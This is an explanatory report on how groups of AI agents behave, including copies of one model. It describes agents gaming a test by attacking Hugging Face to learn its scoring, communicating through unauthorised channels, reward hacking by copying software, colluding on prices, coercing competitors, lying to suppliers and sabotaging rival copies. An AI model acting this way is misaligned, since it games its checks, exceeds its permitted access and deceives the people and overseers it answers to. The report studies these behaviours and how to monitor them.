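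Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an open agreement, since competing shops with equal costs would also end up at the same price. The important measure is how far the price stays above 10. Anthropic counts the result as collusion and links it to the tendency of agents built on the same model to act alike.

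Calvano's programs had to discover punishment through reward, whereas a language model's training text already includes descriptions of price wars. The instruction to maximize profit was enough for the model to use that knowledge. The pricing game gave it no reward, so a regulator trying to prevent such a cartel would learn little from looking at rewards.

An arms race can also develop without any training. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They soon treated one another as saboteurs. Some disabled their rivals' accounts or wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and others disguised their own programs to escape them. The copies countered one another's measures, as in hide-and-seek, but within four hours instead of over hundreds of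 millions of games. With the newest model tested, Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

### The vending machine business

The company Andon Labs tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, where an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs tells the agents in the prompt that only the most profitable will be allowed to continue and the others will be shut down.

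Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in the Arena, an earlier version of the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supply in order to dictate its prices. The model also knowingly kept a duplicate delivery it hadn't been billed for. Its two opponents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did neither. However, TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in its own earlier Arena test, Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival to sell bottled water at three dollars and raised the price of its Kit Kats by 75% when another machine ran out. Opus 4.6 had also indicated that it knew it was in a simulation.

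The prompt accounts for some of this, because it told the models to beat their rivals or be shut down. But Anthropic also found a cause in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, and left it out for Opus 4.8.

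Andon Labs then tested Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench 2, the version without competing machines, and found no clear cases of the earlier misconduct. But the model also fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7, final balance | Opus 4.8, final balance |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole drop. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that at maximum effort Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. It therefore had to condense its record of past events more than twice as often, and may have forgotten more. Its balance was 73% lower than Opus 4.7's at maximum effort, but 27% lower at high effort, where it reasoned much less.

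This is the closest that any leading developer's documents come to Ngo's concern. Training meant to teach a model to do business and protect itself from cheats also made it more willing to deceive. Anthropic doesn't say whether the adversarial agents were also learning, so there may have been no autocurriculum. The two models may also differ in other ways, and the system card gives no results for Opus 4.7 with only this training removed.

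The behaviour returned within two weeks in the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model planned to make a competitor dependent on its supplies and lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer. In the Arena, where it competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more often because it interacted much more with the other agents.

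## What happens when the agents are copies of one model?

When a rat learns to press a lever, the rat in the next chamber still has to learn for itself. Companies that train language models run thousands of attempts at once from a single set of weights, then combine the results into one update. If one copy earns a reward, the update changes every later copy, including those working on other tasks. When the copies act as separate agents, researchers call this parameter sharing.

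### How one copy's reward changes the rest

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each attempt a task, and 1% of them show an unusual habit, such as leaving a note for other copies. Attempts with the habit succeed 60% of the time and the others succeed 20% of the time. A success scores 1 and a failure 0. The model learns by REINFORCE, as in the earlier example with two actions, with a step size of 0.01 for each attempt, and training adds up all 1,000 changes before the next round. If p is the current probability of the habit, the gap between the two preferences shifts in the habit's favour by an average of

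2 × 0.01 × 1,000 × p(1 − p) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 8p(1 − p)

| Updates | Copies with the habit, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 13 | 106 |
| 15 | 477 |
| 16 | 870 |

The habit stays rare for the first ten updates because few copies show it and earn the rewards that strengthen it. Six updates later, most copies show it. If the 1,000 agents had separate weights and the same step size, each would learn only from its own attempts and would need about 13,500 rounds to learn as much as the shared model does in 15. A larger step size would speed up their learning but also make it depend more on luck.

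Rare habits are also more likely to appear in large batches. A habit that appears in one attempt in 10,000 has a 1% chance of appearing in 100 trials with a rat, but a 63% chance in a batch of 10,000 rollouts. The benefit of the habit is fixed in the example, but notes become more useful as more copies read them, so a habit like this could spread even faster.

### Coordination and variety

Engineers share weights because it usually helps a team learn. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) explains that sharing effectively multiplies the training data by the number of matching agents. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compared teams with and without shared weights on ten StarCraft battle maps, and the teams that shared won more often on all ten. The difference was under one percentage point on an easy map, but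 on one hard map the teams that shared won 90.6% of battles and the others won 13.0%. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) found that in some environments the benefit tended to be larger where rewards were rare, which would make sense if agents learn from one another's lucky successes.

Sharing one model makes it harder for agents to behave differently from one another. Suppose ten agents score only if the first five go left and the other five go right, and all ten receive the same input. With one shared policy, they can do no better than choose at random, which succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, while ten separate networks could succeed every time. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the loss in performance from sharing a policy can grow exponentially with the number of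 agents. In *Prism* (2026), shared weights did better in games where the agents should all attack the same target, and separate weights did better when each agent controlled a different part of a robot's body.

In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) worked out which rewards make differences between agents worthwhile. Suppose two agents divide their effort between two tasks, and the team's reward is the lower of its two task scores. If each task's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it, identical agents have to split their effort and earn 0.5, while two specialists earn 1. If each task's score is the average effort, both teams earn 0.5.

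Copies can behave differently because they can respond to different inputs. Giving each agent an identifying number is often enough to solve problems like the one with ten agents. In experiments by Amir and colleagues, the advantage of separate networks disappeared as the agents received richer observations. A language model's input is very rich, so a prompt can make one copy act as a manager and another as a programmer. In OpenAI's system for developers, subagents run on the same model as the agent that starts them.

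But sharing weights doesn't give copies a shared interest. Suppose two copies play the earlier prisoner's dilemma and both cooperate 90% of the time. If training credits each copy with its own points, both learn to defect, just as separate networks do. If training credits each with the pair's total, cooperating earns an average of 5.9 points and defecting 4.7, so both learn to cooperate.

### The Hugging Face incident

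In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking skill. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but many of them found an unauthorised way to communicate, and together they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, which sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

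The agents turned to one another mainly when they were stuck. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks in the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test was scored, so they could pass without solving their tasks as intended.

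The technical report also describes how the behaviour developed in training. OpenAI trains its leading models to work in teams through an official collaboration tool, which lets an agent delegate work to subagents and exchange information with them. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning agents had written during earlier training and found that, in rare cases, they had improvised other ways to communicate when the tool was turned off. Some had left notes in a shared system, often as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone, and began to use the same place to collaborate. In May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking others to upload it.

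OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs that produced the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents against OpenAI's intentions, rose sharply. In a hypothetical example, serious messages might rise from 2 to 30 per 100,000 attempts while harmless unauthorised ones fall from 98 to 70. The total would still be 100, so a developer who only counted unauthorised messages would see no change.

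### Reinforcement during training

A policy gradient method would produce this pattern if messages that obtained an answer led to reward and idle notes did not. Tasks that no agent can solve properly would make the effect stronger. As in the earlier examples with eight attempts, the model learns nothing if every copy fails. But if one of the eight gets the answer from another agent and passes, the group's average is 0.125, and the update strengthens everything in that attempt with a weight of 0.875. The only thing a model can learn from such a task is therefore how to cheat. OpenAI did not mean to train on such tasks, but says that faults in its systems and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

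In one example from OpenAI, a single agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, submitted an exact copy and received a positive reward. Cheating of this general kind became more common over the training runs behind the July incident.

The evidence about communication is less direct. Serious cases could also have increased because the model became more capable and found better uses for the notes it came across. A better test would be to train two copies from the same starting point and withhold the reward from one of them whenever its success depended on unauthorised messages. OpenAI instead based its account on a review of old records. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account also lacks outside confirmation.

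### Generalisation from teamwork

Reinforcement can't explain the first unauthorised message, because it can only strengthen something an agent has already done. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as generalisation from training with the collaboration tool, where working with other agents leads to reward. Animals generalise too, so a pigeon trained to peck at a red disc will also peck at an orange one, though less often.

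Some of what the agents did in July fits this explanation. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts, because the results would help others. An agent might learn to do this if it were rewarded for a team's result, but would have no reason to if it were rewarded only for its own task. One researcher told the investigators that training agents to collaborate in certain cases could explain why they accepted requests from strangers on the board.

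But many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing, so they had little to lose. The investigators also had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, with more than one motive allowed per agent. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, and only 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

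Pretraining might also account for the cooperation, since people's writing is full of colleagues helping one another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson mentions a UK AI Security Institute report that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs. Anderson writes that Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, and confirming this would help show how readily different kinds of training produce the behaviour. Comparing models trained with and without a collaboration tool would be a more direct test. Until someone does that, OpenAI's explanation is a plausible conjecture.

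If this is correct, psychology suggests a remedy. Skinner's pigeons learned to peck only at the red light because pecking at the green one was never rewarded. Similarly, agents may need many training tasks in which they can reach other agents but are never rewarded for collaborating with them without permission. OpenAI plans to train agents to resist influence that comes through unverified channels, and to use reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour during training. Because the copies share weights, a successful correction also reaches every later copy.

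### Influence within a run

The July agents were taking a test, so nothing they did changed their weights. Reward therefore can't explain how their behaviour changed over those few days, but messages can. On July 11, after one agent posted a discovery, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues also sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue."

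In rare cases, one agent also restrained another. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea because it would deceive a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

Copies of one model may do the same thing without having communicated, so their influence on each other is easy to overestimate. Two agents set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and the second seems to have had the idea independently. Another agent clearly copied the practice, since it inspected an existing mailbox before making its own. Anderson also notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for a way to cheat. The messages may therefore have encouraged them in something they were already doing.

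Influence within a run also can't explain why the communication started again after OpenAI erased it. On July 6, OpenAI rebuilt the system and wiped the message board that agents had used in June. By July 8, agents had set up new ones. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had begun a smaller one about five hours earlier. With the old messages gone, the tendency to communicate must have come from the model's weights together with the situation it was in. This doesn't show whether the tendency arose from reward, generalisation or general problem-solving ability.

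A second case suggests that the July incident was not an isolated accident. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki, mostly from May and June 2026. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used the wiki to share answers to timed web-search questions. The researchers who found the posts think these agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. They don't know whether the agents were being trained or tested. If the agents were being trained, the shared answers may have earned rewards.

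Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, which weakens the independent findings because copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no case of Sol lying but could not rule it out.

### Copies that think alike

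In experiments in August 2026, Anthropic studied how similar copies of a model are when they aren't being trained. The researchers gave agents tasks and observed what they did, so the results describe models with fixed weights and don't show what the models learned from any reward.

In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

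In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which similar agents could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. If every agent is certain to make the same choice, either all cooperate or all defect, and cooperating gives each agent a higher reward. The agents either didn't reason this way or didn't act on it.

Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance", meaning they often act alike where people would act differently. It expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. Copies can divide up work when they communicate. When 45 agents with the same prompt and a shared forum searched for security flaws in software, they built their own tools and learned to specialise in different types of flaw.

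Some of the sameness may come from reinforcement learning, which can narrow the range of a model's answers. Anthropic's experiments did not test this.

Whatever its cause, similarity makes it more likely that many agents will make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake. On average, one of them will make it, whether or not they are alike. If the agents are independent, five or more will make it only about 0.3% of the time, and all 100 will practically never make it. If they are perfect copies in identical situations, there is a 1% chance that all 100 will make it. Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes.

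Copies of a model are also poor at catching each other's errors. If a model misses 10% of the errors in a program and an independent reviewer also misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If the reviewer is a copy that misses the same errors, 10% get through. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

### Safe agents in unsafe groups

Anderson argues that many safety properties are "non-compositional", meaning that a group may lack a property that each of its members has. In one of Anthropic's experiments, for example, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. One agent can keep checking whether the system is free without causing harm, but the agents did this up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

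The more serious example in Anderson's essay is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude divide the work into parts that looked harmless, then gave the parts to other copies. Safeguards that checked each part separately did not detect the campaign. The cartel in the earlier pricing experiments also existed only at the level of the group.

Anderson also argues that a model can pass its safety tests and many copies of it can still fail later. A model might misbehave only in particular circumstances, such as when it faces an impossible task or reads a persuasive message from other agents. Developers can miss this because they often look for a hidden goal that a model pursues everywhere. If many copies face the same circumstances, they may all misbehave at about the same time.

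The Hugging Face incident is weaker support for this argument than it first appears. It could show that safety doesn't carry over to a group only if the agents were safe individually, and they weren't. They had learned to cheat in training, and OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its Codex coding product could cut a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task to less than 1% of its original level. OpenAI does not say whether this would work on hundreds of agents that were already encouraging one another.

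Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It is less certain whether being in a group also made the agents behave worse. Anderson thinks it did, but calls these claims somewhat speculative and says it is not yet clear how strong the spread from agent to agent is. The essay also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the risk of misaligned ideas spreading between agents is currently easy to reduce.

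Developers could measure how working in a group changes a model's behavior by giving the model the same tasks alone and in a group. Few publish such tests. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent evaluation in companies' system cards is Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic tests of group abilities for Claude Opus 5.
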